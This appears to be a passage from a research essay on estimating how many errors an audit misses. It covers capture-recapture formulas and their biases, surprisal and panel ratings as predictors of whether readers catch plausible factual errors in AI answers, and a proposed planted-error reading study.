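An audit finds only the errors its checkers notice. The mathematician George Pólya published a way to estimate the rest in 1976. Suppose two proofreaders work independently on the same text. One finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The first reader found 18 of the second reader's 24 errors, or 75%. If that reader also found 75% of all the errors, the total is 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40. In general, with A and B errors found and C in common,

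estimated total = A × B ÷ C

The readers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* gives a direct formula for the remainder, (A − C) × (B − C) ÷ C, which here is 12 × 6 ÷ 18 = 4. It also traces the idea back before Pólya, to demographers in 1949 and to the physicist Ernest Rutherford's counts of flashes of light. Biologists call the method *capture-recapture* because they use it to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals in a second catch.

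Small changes in the overlap change the estimate considerably. With 16 errors in common instead of 18, the estimated total is 45 and seven errors remain. With 20 in common, the total is 36 and two remain. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, provided the readers are independent and every error is equally easy for a given reader to find. For readers who catch 75% and 60% of errors, his theorem guarantees an estimate within 10% of the truth, with 95% probability, only when the text contains about 53,000 errors. That bound is very conservative, but with 40 errors the estimate would still typically be off by about three, nearly as many as the four errors estimated to remain.

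The assumption that all errors are equally easy to find is a bigger problem. Suppose the text also contains 20 plausible errors that neither reader can recognise. The readers still find 30 and 24 errors with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 40. The true total is 60, so 24 errors remain undetected instead of the estimated four.

The estimate is also too low when plausible errors are hard, but not impossible, to catch. For example, a text might contain 40 salient errors, each with a 90% chance of being caught by any given reader, and 60 plausible errors, each with a 10% chance.

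| | Salient | Plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by each reader | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Found by both | 32.4 | 0.6 | 33 |

The estimated total is 42 × 42 ÷ 33, or about 53. The readers have found 51 different errors, so they would conclude that two or three remain, when 49 do. The estimate is too low because both lists consist mostly of easy errors. This makes them overlap heavily, as they would if the readers had been thorough, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

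*The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* (Tierney, 1983) shows that the average catch rate underestimates how many errors survive repeated readings when some errors are harder to catch than others. If p is the chance of catching an error in one reading, the expected share of errors left after k readings is the average of (1 − p)^k. When p varies between errors, this is always larger than the figure calculated from the average p. Tierney reports that, with an average catch rate of 90% and a standard deviation of 0.05, the true number of errors left after four readings can be 22 times the estimate. The reported standard deviation appears to be wrong, because the parameters in the paper's table imply about 0.10, and 0.05 would give a ratio of only about three.

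Tests on real documents support the theory. Briand and colleagues applied several versions of capture-recapture to inspections of eight software specifications by NASA professionals, and the estimates were usually too low. No version was satisfactory with fewer than four readers. With four or five readers, versions that allow some faults to be harder to find than others had a median error between 5% and 16%. The true errors may be larger, because the estimates were compared with a count of known faults, which included some found later in development but not those that nobody ever found.

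El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, are more optimistic about using two readers. In their simulations, a version of the formula corrected for small samples was often good enough for deciding whether to inspect a document again. That is easier than measuring how many plausible errors remain.

The estimate can also be too high. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, explains that the overlap shrinks when two testers use different techniques. This could happen if researchers paired a person with a model. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers of research papers mostly flagged different paragraphs. Two people relying on the same surface cues, as Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators did, would make the estimate too low. Researchers can't assume that the two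 biases cancel out.

Proofreaders are looking for errors, so their catch rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users notice them. Capture-recapture is more useful for checking an audit. If two fact-checkers independently examine the same answers and the lists of errors they find barely overlap, they have probably missed many others. A large overlap is weaker evidence that they missed few, because both may have accepted the same invented quotes.

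### Predicting detection without readers

It would be much cheaper to predict which errors people will miss. One candidate is *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected a word is to a language model:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

If a model gives "1994" a probability of 1/16 after "She took her medical degree in", the surprisal of "1994" is 4 bits. If it gives "1894" a probability of 1/4,096, the surprisal is 12 bits. Surprisal could measure the chance that an error is caught if readers notice errors with high surprisal and miss those with low surprisal.

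There is good evidence that surprisal predicts how long people take to read a word. *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019) found that this holds even in text containing misspelled words. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), surprisal also tracked reading difficulty in incoherent passages containing a distracting phrase that made them seem coherent. This is encouraging because readers fall for the Moses illusion for a similar reason.

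Other results are less favourable. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on unacceptable sentences that people tend to accept, and none of the models consistently showed the same illusions. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) examines why models underestimate how hard people find sentences that lead them towards a wrong interpretation, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell".

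None of these studies measured whether people catch false facts. No published study appears to have tested whether surprisal predicts how often readers detect factual errors in AI answers, so evaluators have no basis yet for weighting errors by surprisal.

Surprisal could fail as a measure because true statements can be surprising too. A model that wrote an error probably assigned it a high probability, so researchers should calculate surprisal with a different model. That model must also have the same information as the reader. If the model has Tarrowby's correct graduation year, 1996, then "1994" would have high surprisal, but a reader who doesn't know Tarrowby would not be surprised.

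The alternative is to ask a panel of people to rate how plausible each detail seems before they learn which are false. The advantage is that the raters are human, and researchers can recruit pharmacists to predict what pharmacists will notice. But people examine a statement when they are asked to rate it, and a date that looks doubtful on its own may go unnoticed in the middle of a paragraph. No study appears to have tested whether such ratings predict which errors people catch in AI answers either. The nearest evidence is Nahar and colleagues' comparison of minor and major fabrications, but the researchers set those categories themselves.

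*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes 54 trivia sentences, each with a correct version and two wrong ones. For example, one wrong version calls the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat, and the other calls him a mouse, an error people notice more easily. Researchers could first test whether surprisal and panel ratings predict which of these sentences fool people. They would then have to repeat the test with dates and quotations, because most people know that Snoopy is a dog but not when Tarrowby graduated.

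### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Realism | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Moderate: hundreds of paid readers | Realistic task, artificial setting | Planted errors may be too easy to catch |
| Random audit | High: tens of thousands of claims to check | Real users and real errors | Misses silent detection and whatever the checkers miss |
| Two-reader estimate | Low to moderate | Poor, because readers hunt for errors | Too low when the same errors escape both readers |
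| Surprisal | Very low | No readers involved | Unknown, because nobody has tested it on detection |
| Panel ratings | Low | Poor, because rating prompts doubt | Unknown, for the same reason |

Planting errors is the best way to find out whether plausibility itself makes readers miss them, because researchers can hold everything else constant. Only an audit can show how common such errors are in practice. A developer with access to conversation logs could do both, but outside researchers would probably have to start with planted errors.

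### A study that could count against the thesis

Suppose researchers prepare short biographies of 90 little-known scientists who died before 1950, so that the study doesn't spread falsehoods about living people. Each biography must include a detail that readers can verify online in a few minutes. Readers then assign each scientist to one of two exhibition rooms, depending on whether the scientist graduated before a certain year.

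Each of the 90 biographies has a true version, one with a plausible wrong year and one with an absurd wrong year. The researchers set the cut-off so that both wrong years put the scientist in the same wrong room. For half of the biographies, the plausible wrong year is a mistake that a current model made, and for the other half the researchers invent it. If readers catch the model's mistakes and the invented ones equally often, the objection to planted errors is much weaker.

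In the study, 2,700 people are randomly assigned to the versions, 900 to each. Everyone reads ten biographies, at most one of which contains an error, and can search the web. Half of each group is offered a £5 bonus for putting all ten scientists in the right rooms. At £12 an hour for 15 minutes' work, basic pay would total £8,100, and bonuses would add at most £6,750.

An error counts as caught if the reader corrects it, reports it or declines to use it before submitting the answer. The main outcome is the difference in catch rates between plausible and absurd years, with and without the bonus. The researchers would also log searches to separate readers who never doubted the year from those who checked but failed to find the right one.

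A large difference without the bonus would be unsurprising, so the thesis depends on the difference persisting when readers have something to lose by making a mistake. If readers with £5 at stake caught plausible errors nearly as often as absurd ones, say within ten percentage points, that result would count against the thesis, because it would suggest that people mostly leave errors unchecked when little depends on them. A persistent difference would be less decisive, because doctors might still check a dose more carefully when a patient's safety is at stake than these readers check a date for £5.

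The researchers should also test whether the catch rates would change conclusions about models. They could audit a random sample of answers from several models, weight the errors by the measured catch rates and estimated harm, and compare the resulting ranking with one based on a simple error count. If the two rankings were the same, evaluators would lose little by counting all errors equally, even if readers missed most of the plausible ones.
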